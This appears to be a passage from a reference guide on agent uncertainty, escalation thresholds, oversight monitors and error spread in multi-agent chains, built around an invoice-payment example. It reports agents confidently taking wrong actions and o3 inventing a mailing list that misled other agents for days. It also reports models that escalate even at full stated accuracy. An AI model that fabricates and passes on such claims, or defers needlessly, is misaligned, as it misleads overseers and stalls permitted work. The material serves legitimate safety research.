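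Qwen3.5-9B's estimates of its chance of success were on average 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Llama-3.1-8B was overconfident throughout, by 30 points early on and 83 points at the end. Most runs that last that long are failing, and the agents did not lower their estimates nearly enough. A formula based only on the number of steps taken ranked the runs better than either agent did, with AUROCs of 0.76 against 0.53 for Qwen and 0.77 against 0.29 for Llama.

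Recalibrating Llama's estimates reduced the calibration error to almost zero, but only by giving nearly every step the same score. The AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, so the recalibrated estimates were a real example of estimate A.

ALFWorld also lets researchers identify an agent's first mistake. On average, Qwen made it about a third of the way through a run, and Llama about a fifth. Qwen's average stated confidence in the mistaken action was 86% and Llama's was 84%, so a confidence threshold would let such mistakes through. No more than 10% of those runs went on to succeed.

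A more capable model may not solve the problem. On 300 questions that required several searches, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72% correctly, compared with 66% for the older Qwen2.5-32B, but its calibration error was about twice as large. Lin and colleagues caution that these results apply only to the configurations they tested.

### Signals from the model's internal state

As a model works, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers can save these from many runs, label each run a success or a failure, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the hidden states. Lin and colleagues cite evidence from question answering that probes can distinguish questions nobody could answer from those a larger model could answer. Hidden states therefore contain some information that the model's answers don't show.

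Running a probe takes little compute, but the company needs access to the model's internals and enough labelled runs to train the probe. It would also probably have to train a new probe whenever it changed models.

Results for agents are weak so far. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, tested probes on two models that each attempted 500 tasks ten times. Early in a run, the probes and the study's other kinds of monitor were poor at predicting which attempts at the same task would fail. The signal improved later in the run, when intervening could save less.

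### Predictors trained on past runs

A predictor can instead learn from the visible record of past runs: the agent's reasoning, commands and tool results. This works even without access to the model's internals. Some researchers have reported AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94, but much of that apparent performance may come from recognising hard tasks.

In an example from Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the agent and scores each attempt by its task's failure rate achieves an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.50 because all ten attempts have the same score.

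Shi and Assunção found the same effect in 3,492 runs by seven models on 500 software problems. A score based only on how often other models failed each problem reached 0.92. Predictors based on the run itself reached about 0.62, and they added nothing measurable once the researchers accounted for the problem's difficulty and the model's general ability. The main predictors were simple text classifiers, so a better one might detect something they missed.

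A predictor that only recognises difficult types of invoice can still help the invoice company. If blurred scans from overseas suppliers often lead to wrong matches, the officer can review those invoices. Difficulty is also partly predictable before the agent starts. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a model by Ge and colleagues that reached 0.84 on unseen programming tasks without observing a run.

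This kind of predictor is much less useful for deciding whether to interrupt an agent halfway through. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that, with a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early became worthwhile only when the AUROC within a task reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. The early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

### Comparing 14 estimators with the effect of stepping in

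All the tests so far measure whether an estimate predicts failure. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, also measured whether intervening would have helped. They collected 1,864 runs from two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on three sets of tasks: ALFWorld; WebShop, a simulated online shop; and AppWorld, where the agent writes code to operate simulated phone and web apps.

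For every step except the last in each run, the researchers then replayed the work up to that point, inserted one message and let the agent continue to the end. The message came from one of four sources: the agent's own reflection, a critic that checked the work, a stronger model that chose the next action, or an adviser with notes on past failures. The researchers used about 82,000 such continuations to measure how much each message raised or lowered the final score.

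At each step they also computed 14 uncertainty estimates, in four families. The token counts below are for Gemma on AppWorld, where an ordinary step used about 7,500 tokens.

| Family | Estimators | What they measure | Extra tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 3 | How likely the model was to write this text | 0 |
| Entropy and similar | 5 | How spread out the alternatives were | 0 |
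| Pointwise mutual information | 4 | How much the earlier context raised the text's probability | 150 |
| Self-evaluation | 2 | P(True), in two forms | 7,559, or 33 if the software has stored the context |

Li and colleagues left out methods that need several answers at every step, such as semantic entropy. On AppWorld, a classifier that combined all 14 estimates detected failed runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. Such a classifier is useful, but it would still raise many false alarms.

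Different estimators were best at detecting failing runs and at locating the steps where a message helped. The correlation between the estimators' rankings on the two tasks was −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen. P(True) was one of the worst detectors of failing runs for Gemma and worse than chance for Qwen, but it was the most consistent guide to where a message would help. Even so, for messages from the adviser, its ordering of the steps in a failed run typically had a correlation of only 0.15 with their ordering by actual benefit.

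Stated confidence, which they tested separately, was even less informative. Gemma claimed to be 100% confident at 86% of its steps.

### Why predicting failure is not enough

Suppose two invoice matches each have a 50% chance of being wrong. In one case, two suppliers have similar names and the officer knows which one sent the invoice. In the other, the scan has cut off the account number and the officer can't read it either. A perfectly calibrated estimate gives both matches the same score, but five minutes of the officer's time helps only with the first.

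Intervening can also hurt performance. When Li and colleagues inserted a message at a random step of a successful AppWorld run, the average score fell by up to 14 percentage points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen, depending on the source of the message. A monitor that interrupts too many successful runs can therefore do more harm than good.

They instead trained a monitor on the measured benefit of stepping in, using all 14 estimates as inputs, and limited how many successful runs it could disturb. It improved the results in all 12 combinations of task set, model and timing, by 7.8 points on average. Some of that gain came from running the agent again from the same step. With that effect subtracted, the monitor still beat the five existing methods in 10 of the 12 combinations.

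The most direct evidence comes from changing only what the monitor learned to predict. Gemma completed 69.0% of the AppWorld tasks without help. When the monitor could review a finished run and choose where to restart it, training it to predict failure raised this to 69.3%, and training it to predict benefit raised it to 73.4%. When it had to decide while the agent was working, as a check before a payment would, the figures were 72.5% and 73.6%. The advantage of predicting benefit was therefore much smaller when the monitor had to decide during the run, which is the setting that matters most to the invoice company.

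Other tests support the distinction. In *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), the same change of training target cut regret, the value lost by not making the best available choice, from 0.51 to 0.09 on ALFWorld, but the gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) estimates that even perfect prediction of failure would improve results by only 4 to 8 percentage points, because correcting an agent partway through has its own drawbacks.

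In Li and colleagues' experiments, language models provided the help. A finance officer who can phone the supplier has information that no model in the network has, so human intervention might be worth considerably more than help from a model. The company would have to measure this itself, by recording what the officer changed and whether the change was right. Building a table like Li and colleagues' is expensive, and they expect each new task set, agent and kind of help to need its own measurements.

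## Deciding when an agent should ask instead of act

Suppose the payment agent's confidence in its next payment is 96% and well calibrated. Whether it should act depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much trouble it would be to ask. The escalation threshold is the confidence below which an agent should pass the decision on instead of acting.

### The basic rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the threshold from two costs. Let *p* be the probability that the action is right, *c* the cost of a review and *L* the loss from a wrong action. Acting without a review has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *L*. Asking costs *c*, if the reviewer always gets the answer right. Asking is therefore cheaper when *c* is less than (1 − *p*) × *L*, or equivalently when

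*p* < 1 − *c* / *L*

For the invoice company, the threshold is 1 − 5/200, or 0.975. At 96% confidence the agent should ask, because paying would lose $8 on average and a review costs $5. At 99% the expected loss is only $2, so the agent should pay.

Each kind of action needs its own threshold. The threshold is 0.875 for a small payment that would lose $40 if wrong, and 0.997 for a large payment to a new supplier that would lose $1,640. *L* should include only losses that asking first would prevent, so an overpayment that the supplier would credit back hardly counts. If a mistake would cost less than $5, the threshold is below zero and the agent should never ask.

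The rule also needs an estimate that discriminates. If every payment got the average figure of 99%, the agent would never ask.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that a constant bias in the estimate shifts the threshold by the same amount. If the agent overstates its chance of being right by three percentage points, it behaves as if the threshold were 0.945. It would then make a payment with a true chance of 95%, at an expected loss of $10, when asking would have cost $5.

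Small biases are hard to detect at this level. The company would need to check roughly 1,000 payments near the threshold, which would cost about $5,000, to measure their success rate to within about half a percentage point (one standard error).

### When the reviewer misses errors

The rule so far assumes a perfect reviewer. The extension below is this reference's own derivation, not a result from DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju.

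Suppose the reviewer catches a share *r* of the wrong actions and never spoils a correct one. (In the earlier formula for approval gates, *r* was the recoverable share of a loss. Here it is the catch rate.) Asking now costs *c* plus the expected loss from errors the reviewer misses, which is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*) × *L*. This total is lower than the cost of acting when

*p* < 1 − *c* / (*rL*)

With a catch rate of 50%, the invoice company's threshold is 1 − 5/(200 × 0.5), or 0.95. The table shows the threshold at different catch rates, and the cost of asking about a payment that has a 90% chance of being right. Making that payment without asking would cost $20 on average.

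| Catch rate | Threshold | Expected cost of asking at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.975 | $5 |
| 50% | 0.95 | $15 |
| 25% | 0.90 | $20 |
| 10% | 0.75 | $23 |
| 2.5% | 0 | $24.50 |

An agent should ask less often when its reviewer is worse, because each $5 review prevents fewer errors. The payments are still just as risky, so if the company can't accept the remaining errors, it should find a better reviewer or block the action.

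Reviewers also reject a share *s* of the correct payments they see, at a cost of *K* each, which lowers the threshold to (*rL* − *c*) / (*rL* + *sK*). For example, rejecting 2% of correct payments at $50 each lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.94.

The $5 figure assumes that the officer has time to spare. On a full day, each new question displaces another. If the least valuable check of the day would prevent an expected loss of $12, asking costs $12 rather than $5, and the threshold for a perfect reviewer falls from 0.975 to 0.94.

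### Choosing a success rate instead of a price

The harm from some mistakes is hard to quantify. An earlier method from robotics avoids the need to do so by letting the designer choose how often the work must succeed. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) considered a robot told to put "the bowl" in a microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter.

A robot can use conformal prediction to decide when to ask a person for help. A language model lists possible next actions and gives each a probability. In one study, the model was run on 400 scenarios with known answers to see how low the probability of the correct action tended to fall. The results were used to set a cutoff that the correct action would pass in, say, 85% of cases. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every action above the cutoff. If only one remains, the robot takes it. Otherwise it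 shows a person the remaining actions and asks them to choose.

The method guarantees the chosen success rate even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, provided that new scenarios come from the same population as the test scenarios and the person answers correctly. A fraudster with a new kind of forgery breaks the first assumption. The guarantee also counts all failures equally, so a $40 mistake matters as much as a $1,640 one.

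*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) is a later version for teams of robots. If one robot is unsure, the team first replans in a different order and asks a person only if the doubt remains.

### The thresholds models use by default

If nobody gives an agent a threshold, when it asks depends on its model's tendencies. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured these tendencies in eight models from four families. Four of their five datasets recorded ordinary decisions: whether a hotel guest cancelled, whether a lender approved a loan, whether people rated a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. The fifth, on whom a self-driving car should save, was a side test.

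Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person. The prompt included an accuracy figure, such as a statement that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It did not mention costs. The researchers fitted a line to the results and found the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time:

| Model | Implicit threshold |
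|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even with an accuracy figure of 100%. Some models' actual behaviour was erratic, so a single number is a rough summary.

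None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the models had no costs to work with. The spread is still a practical problem, because if the invoice company replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and changed nothing else, the implicit threshold could drop by 38 points. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

The researchers then removed the accuracy figure. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated without the figure. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%), this estimate was higher than the model's real accuracy. The inference assumes that removing the figure affects escalation only through the model's confidence, which may not be entirely true.

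GPT-5-mini's inferred confidence averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was up to 38 percentage points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. On the self-driving dilemmas, the six models tested escalated 68% to 100% of the time, with or without the accuracy figure.

### Stating costs, reasoning and fine-tuning

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next tried to move the thresholds. They told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which makes the correct threshold for answering 75% confidence, and varied how much the models reasoned before answering. The table shows how often each model made the better choice under that ratio.

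| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs added | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Costs alone made almost no difference to Qwen but helped GPT-5-mini considerably. Both did best with costs and reasoning together, though GPT-5-mini still chose wrongly about one time in eight. The reasoning runs used only 50 scenarios per condition, versus 250 for the others.

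Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy figure from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly at least 98% of the time in every test, including on the film dataset, which was not used in training.

When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used its own guess at the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. Many decisions were so clear-cut that a rough guess was enough. At the four-to-one cost ratio, where the guess mattered, the score was 48% to 68%.

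Fine-tuning had therefore taught the model to apply the rule, but not to estimate its chance of being right. One line of ordinary code can apply the rule by comparing a probability with 0.975, so the invoice company would do better to work on estimating that probability accurately.

The tests were also simpler than most agents' work. Every task had two possible answers, the prompt usually gave the accuracy, and both costs were fixed and known. A payment agent, for example, can take many actions and isn't told how often it is right.

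### Asking partway through a task

An agent that takes many steps can ask for help now, finish the work, or gather a little more evidence before deciding. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) works out when a weaker model should stop mid-answer and hand over to a stronger one. The same mathematics can describe handing over to a person, with different costs.

The method keeps a running estimate of the chance that the weaker model will succeed. After each step, it updates the odds using Bayes' rule:

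new odds = old odds × (how common this evidence is in successful runs ÷ how common it is in failed runs)

The evidence could be the entropy of the model's next token. The system learns how to interpret it from past runs with known outcomes.

Shaikh's simpler rule compares asking immediately with finishing the task alone. The agent should ask if its estimated chance of success is below

*q* − *γ*/*L* + *m*/*L*

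Here *q* is the chance that the helper is right, *γ* is the cost of asking and *m* is the cost of the remaining work. If the officer is always right and no work remains, the invoice company's threshold is 0.975, as before. If finishing would use another $2 of computation, the threshold rises to 0.985, because asking now saves the $2.

The simpler rule ignores the option of waiting and asking later. Suppose the matching agent is 90% confident in a match (odds of 9 to 1). For ten cents, it can look up the purchase order, which confirms 11 out of 12 correct matches but only 1 out of 12 wrong ones. If the order confirms the match, the odds rise to 99 to 1 (99% confidence). If it doesn't, they fall to 9 to 11 (45% confidence).

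The lookup has a five-in-six chance of returning a confirmation, so the agent's average confidence afterward is still 90%. But the result can change what the agent does. If the lookup returns a confirmation, the agent pays, at an expected loss of $2. Otherwise, it asks the officer, which costs $5. Including the ten cents for the lookup, the average cost is $2.60, compared with $5 for asking immediately and $20 for paying immediately.

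Waiting to ask made sense here because looking something up takes little effort and does no harm. If the next step were the payment itself, the agent would have to ask before paying.

Shaikh finds the best rule by working backwards from the last step, comparing the loss from asking at each step with the expected loss from continuing. If the pieces of evidence are independent once the outcome is known, the best rule has a threshold at every step, though the thresholds need not steadily rise or fall.

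Shaikh simulated 40,000 questions. The weaker model answered 60% correctly and the stronger one 90%, and each answer took up to 40 steps. The simulation assigned a penalty of 1 to an error, 0.15 to asking, and 0.002 to each step.

| Policy | Correct | Computing cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model only | 60.1% | 0.080 |
| Stronger model only | 90.1% | 0.150 |
| Simpler rule | 93.4% | 0.129 |
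| Best constant threshold | 95.8% | 0.111 |
| Rule that values waiting | 96.0% | 0.111 |

The simpler rule handed over 62% of questions after one step, before evidence could accumulate. The rule that accounts for the value of waiting handed over only 40% of questions. Its threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 for most of the answer, then rose to 0.75 at the last step.

However, a well-chosen constant threshold did almost as well, so a designer may not need the more complicated rule. As Shaikh points out, the accuracies above 90% also depend on the unrealistic assumption that the stronger model is just as reliable on hard questions as on easy ones.

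Confident mistakes did more damage. When Shaikh altered up to 30% of the failing runs to produce the same evidence as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, yet the system asked for help less often, handing over 37% of questions instead of 47%.

Shaikh also proves that, under the simpler rule, errors in the estimate raise the cost of each decision by at most *L* times their average size. For the invoice company, an average error of one percentage point could cost up to $2 per payment, or $2,000 a day.

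The only real test used two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 257 short programming tasks. The smaller model solved 62.3% and the larger one 80.9%. With a constant threshold, the system handed 37% of the tasks to the larger model, on average 29% of the way through the answer, and solved 74.7% overall. It generated about 30% fewer tokens than a system that always let the smaller model finish before deciding whether to hand over.

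That comparison counts tokens from both models equally, although the larger model uses more computation per token, so the saving in money may be smaller. The larger model also failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one got wrong, so no threshold could have corrected those failures. Because the test used a constant threshold, it provides no evidence about the value of waiting.

### When the agent chooses whether to ask

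In the invoice company, software can hold a payment whether or not the agent asks. Some systems have no such check, so the person sees a decision only if the agent raises it. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this case as a cooperative game. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it.

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
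|---|---|---|
| **Agent acts** | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | The action goes ahead | The person can allow it, replace it or shut the agent down |

Human intervention works only if the agent asks before acting and the officer is alert enough not to approve everything.

Overman and Bayati prove that, under two assumptions, if the agent does better by acting than by asking, its choice to act can't make the person worse off. The first assumption is that the game is a Markov potential game, which means that whenever the agent or the person alone changes their behaviour, their own result changes by exactly as much as a single shared score. The second is that the person gains nothing separately from being asked more often, as they would if they were paid per question.

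If acting benefits the agent, then by the first assumption it also raises the shared score. The person's result is that score plus a part that depends on the agent's behaviour. By the second assumption, that part can't fall, so the person's result can't fall either.

The easiest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the agent and the person the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. The guarantee is then true by definition, since anything that helps one helps the other equally. The hard part becomes writing the reward, because the guarantee does not protect against an unsafe action the company forgets to penalize, such as paying a fraudster.

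Weaker versions allow the agent's and the person's interests to differ. If their results never differ by more than $3, and acting is better for the agent by more than $6, then acting is also better for the person. Another version allows each player a small private reward at every step, but its limit on the person's loss can be very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, which gives each step 99% of the weight of the one before, that limit is 400 times the largest private reward.

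Overman and Bayati trained an agent to cross a simple grid world, then added lava to the map. The agent learned to ask a simulated person for help near the lava, and unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero, even though the person only chose a random safe move.

The researchers also trained two 30-billion-parameter language models, one to act as the agent and one to act as the person, on scenarios such as giving guests access to a smart lock. On 30 test scenarios, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. The researchers had marked which steps were risky and built the penalties into the training. No human took part, so the test can't show how a busy finance officer would respond.

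### Four times to run the check

Estimating an agent's uncertainty at every step would use a lot of computation, and interrupting an agent that is doing well can make its work worse. Checks are most useful before an irreversible action, after a handoff that leaves out information, after the agent finds conflicting evidence, and when the task changes.

Before an irreversible action, the agent should check again even if it was confident earlier. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes customer-service software that, in difficult sessions, pauses before changing a company record. A separate check tests whether the change meets the request, follows earlier instructions, uses the right record and leaves later steps possible. At the invoice company, the check might show that closing a purchase order now would block a second invoice due tomorrow.

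*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) recommends that, when nobody is available to approve an action, the agent be limited to work that someone can undo. For example, the agent could prepare a payment and collect the documents, but not send the money.

An agent that receives a handoff with missing information should check right away. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the example of "give Sarah a bonus", which doesn't specify which Sarah, how much or why. The payroll tool's required fields reveal these gaps, so the agent doesn't need a confidence estimate.

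How soon an agent needs an answer depends on what information is missing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it at different points in the work. The table shows the share of short tasks with online tools that an agent solved at least once in three attempts.

| When the answer arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
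|---|---|---|
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

If an agent has the wrong goal, almost all of its work is wasted, but an agent that lacks a data source can often make progress without it or find it on its own. The orchestrator should therefore confirm what "pay the invoices" covers before assigning any work, while the matching agent can search for a missing supplier number before it asks.

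The steep fall for goals comes from only 18 combinations of task and model. In code repair, supplying the goal 90% of the way through still raised success from 46% to 71%. On simulated office work, the agents failed so often that timing made no clear difference. Late answers can sometimes help, although Gulati and colleagues' summary suggests that they do more harm than good.

Agents don't reliably notice when they are missing information. When Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions in 300 sessions of office work, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 50%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), models solved 75% to 89% of tasks when given complete information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to judge when to ask for missing information.

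Conflicting evidence is the third reason to check. If an invoice is for $1,900 and the purchase order is for $900, the matching agent should explain the conflict and ask rather than pick one. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, counts it as a failure when an agent silently ignores one of two incompatible instructions.

A missing confirmation creates similar doubt. If the bank's website stops responding just after the payment agent submits a payment, submitting it again could pay the supplier twice. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend one limited check, such as looking up the transaction, and then a handover if the result is still unclear.

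Agents may keep working even when they have enough evidence to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested coding agents on faults they could not fix. In 98.6% of runs without a tool for escalating to a person, the agents gathered enough evidence of the obstacle, after about seven or eight steps on average, but kept working. With the tool, GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol took between 2 and 4 further actions, down from between 10 and 11. The tool also created a risk that agents would give up on faults they could have fixed.

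The fourth time an agent should ask is when the task changes. The officer might add refunds to the day's work, or a supplier might ask to switch to direct debit. The agent's confidence and the officer's approval applied only to the old task. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* recommends escalating when a new case falls outside the guidance people have already given.

### What a useful question contains

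A message that says "Confidence 93%. Proceed?" leaves the officer to find out what the problem is. A better one would be:

> Invoice 4471 from Northgate Paper, for $1,900, gives a bank account ending in 3382. Our records have an account ending in 9015, which we last paid in September. We have not sent the payment. Has the supplier confirmed the new account by phone? You can pay the old account, pay the new account or hold the payment. If you don't answer by 4 p.m., the payment will stay on hold, and we may be charged a $15 late fee.

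The officer can see the proposed action, the conflicting evidence, the missing fact, the available choices and what happens if they don't answer. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a proposal for governing agents, would also show the officer the rule that triggered the question and the agent's reasoning about whether the action is allowed.

An agent should word its request to fit its reason for asking. When information is missing, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend naming only the necessary fields and stating what the agent will do once it has them. If the agent needs permission, it should describe the consequences and request explicit approval for that action. In their preliminary test of 144 scenarios, software that enforced such pauses blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. It also interfered with some legitimate work, with a usability score of 75% to 92% on authorised tasks.

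A question with a list of choices is often easier to answer than an open one. If a person asks an agent to "Clean up my Gmail", an example from *AgentAbstain*, the agent could ask whether they want to archive messages, delete them or unsubscribe from mailing lists. Including "none of these" lets the person correct the agent if it has misunderstood the request entirely.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people and agents working together, gives a question a time limit and a default answer. The default should be to hold the payment, as with an unanswered approval request.

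It is less clear whether the agent should include its own recommendation. A recommendation saves time, but the officer may simply agree with it. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* suggests asking for the person's independent judgement first and treats the best way to present questions as an open problem.

There is also little evidence about which questions work best. Gulati and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked more specific questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded in only 3% of sessions, compared with Claude's 11%. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that vague questions are better.

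The company should record the answers as well as the questions. If the officer explains three times in a week that "large" means above $5,000, someone should add that figure to the instructions.

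## How errors and doubt travel from agent to agent

The escalation threshold applies to the chance that an action is right, which no single agent in a chain can estimate. The payment agent can estimate whether it is sending the amount it was given to the account it was given, but the payment is right only if the reading and matching agents were also right.

### When every agent passes and the chain fails

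Suppose the reading, matching and payment agents are each right 99% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one agent makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. The chain is right when all three are right:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.970

The threshold for an average payment was 0.975. Each agent alone exceeds it, so none of them asks the officer. But the payments are right only 97.0% of the time, and the average expected loss is $5.94, which is more than the $5 cost of a review. Over 1,000 invoices, about 30 payments would be wrong, compared with the 10 expected from any one agent's record.

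For the chain to reach 0.975, each of the three agents would have to be right about 99.2% of the time. In a chain of ten, each would need about 99.7%.

Multiplying gives only a first estimate, because errors often have a shared cause. A badly blurred scan might cause all three agents to make mistakes on the same invoice, but the result would still be only one wrong payment. Later agents can also correct earlier agents' errors or introduce errors into correct work. In the table, each agent's own error rate stays at 1% and one assumption changes at a time.

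| Assumption | Chain is right |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 97.0% |
| Half of each agent's errors come from a cause that defeats all three | 98.0% |
| All errors come from such a cause | 99.0% |
| Independent errors, but the matching agent corrects 60% of misread invoices | 97.6% |
| The same, but it also spoils 1% of correctly read invoices | 96.6% |

In the last row, the matching agent leaves more errors than if it had corrected nothing. Because 99 in 100 invoices reach it correctly read, it has many more chances to introduce an error than to fix one. An agent that corrects 60% of misread invoices reduces the total number of errors only if it introduces errors into fewer than about 0.6% of the others.

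Shared causes of error raise the chain's overall success rate but weaken its checks, because an agent that fails on the same scans as the reading agent can't catch the reading agent's mistakes. Some errors also do little harm. If the reading agent garbles a supplier's name, the matching agent may find no record and stop, which delays the invoice but doesn't send money to the wrong place.

The company can find out which row it is in from the finished payments it already samples. A sample of 50 a day for 20 working days would give the success rate of the whole chain with a standard error of about half a percentage point.

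When an instruction is lost, like the dropped hold on the firm in dispute, all three agents can do their jobs perfectly and the result is still wrong. This arithmetic doesn't cover such errors. Reid and colleagues make the general point that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

### What researchers found in failing networks

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the most cited catalogue of such failures. It draws on 1,642 records of runs from seven software frameworks for building agent networks. Human experts reviewed 150 of the records and sorted the failures into 14 types, with high agreement between annotators (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A language model then labelled the full set.

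The failure types fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, such as an ambiguous specification; misalignment between agents; and poor checking of the result. Misalignment between agents made up 32.3% of the failures. Because this is a share of failures rather than of runs, a company can't use it to estimate how often its own network will fail.

It also overstates how much of the trouble comes from communication. In a subset of 210 records, the group's share was 36.9%. Its largest component, at 13.2%, was a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, which can also occur when an agent works alone.

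*MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for agent networks, found that runs with wrong results often finish without a crash or other hard error signal. An alarm triggered only by error messages would therefore miss a misread invoice that leads to a completed payment. When several language models judged the same failures afterwards, they disagreed about the detailed causes.

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) examines where errors start in chains of three agents. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the problem with the planner's answer in view, and a critic reviewed the result. The tests were multiple-choice questions with known answers, so Barrak could check every stage and record whether an agent had corrected a wrong answer or changed a right one to a wrong one.

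Barrak compared simple chains, in which each agent received only the previous answer, with chains that used structured handoffs in a consistent, validated format. The table shows some results on 127 programming questions. Working alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 99.2% correctly, GPT-4o 69.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 53.5%.

| Order of models | Simple chain | Structured handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Claude, Claude | 61.4% | 97.6% |
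| Gemini, Claude, GPT-4o | 71.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Gemini, Gemini, Gemini | 99.2% | 99.2% |

In the second row, Gemini almost certainly started with the right answer, and the later agents replaced it with a wrong one in more than a quarter of cases. In both mixed orders, the simple chain was about as accurate as its last agent.

The structured handoff fixed this completely on the programming questions but helped much less elsewhere. On 283 logic questions, the changes in Barrak's table range from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 3.8. Barrak also credits clear roles and checks for the improvement, but the study doesn't separate their effect from the format's.

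According to Barrak, most errors that the chain never recovered from began with the planner. This is partly because the study attributes the error to the planner whenever all three agents get a question wrong, even if the question was so hard that the other two would have failed on their own. GPT-4o gave a wrong first answer on 40% of one set of exam questions, compared with 7% for Gemini. But with Claude and Gemini after it, GPT-4o's chain still answered 90.9% of those questions correctly.

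The same model could be a good corrector in one position and a risky one in another. As executor, Claude repaired 10% of answers and harmed 0.25%, while as critic it repaired 3% and harmed 1.9%. These rates appear to be shares of all questions, so they also depend on how many mistakes the previous agent left to repair. Gemini repaired 1.3% as executor, but it never followed GPT-4o.

A designer should also ask whether the work needs a chain. The structured chains cost two to three times as much as single models, and the heavier ones took 20 to 25 seconds per question. The best chain, three copies of Gemini, beat one copy by at most 1.1 percentage points. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites similar evidence that single agents with the same tools and information often match or beat networks for much less money. If one agent can read and match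 an invoice as well as two, using one removes a handoff.

### How a guess becomes a fact

When one agent hands work to another, the first agent's doubt is easier to lose than its answer. Suppose the reading agent can't tell whether a smudged digit is a 3 or an 8 and chooses 3. If it passes on only "account ending 3382", the matching agent gets no sign that a digit was unclear. The matching agent can then justifiably report 99% confidence in its own work, given what it received.

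Doubt is lost in the same way when agents summarise their work for later use. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how an agent can often go back to its action log and notice that something doesn't fit. But after enough summaries, only the conclusion is left. The next agent starts from that conclusion and may invent a plausible explanation for whatever is missing.

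An error spread between agents in AI Village, a public project in which several agents work together on an open-ended goal. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that while four of them were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people for no apparent reason and told Anthropic's Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts.

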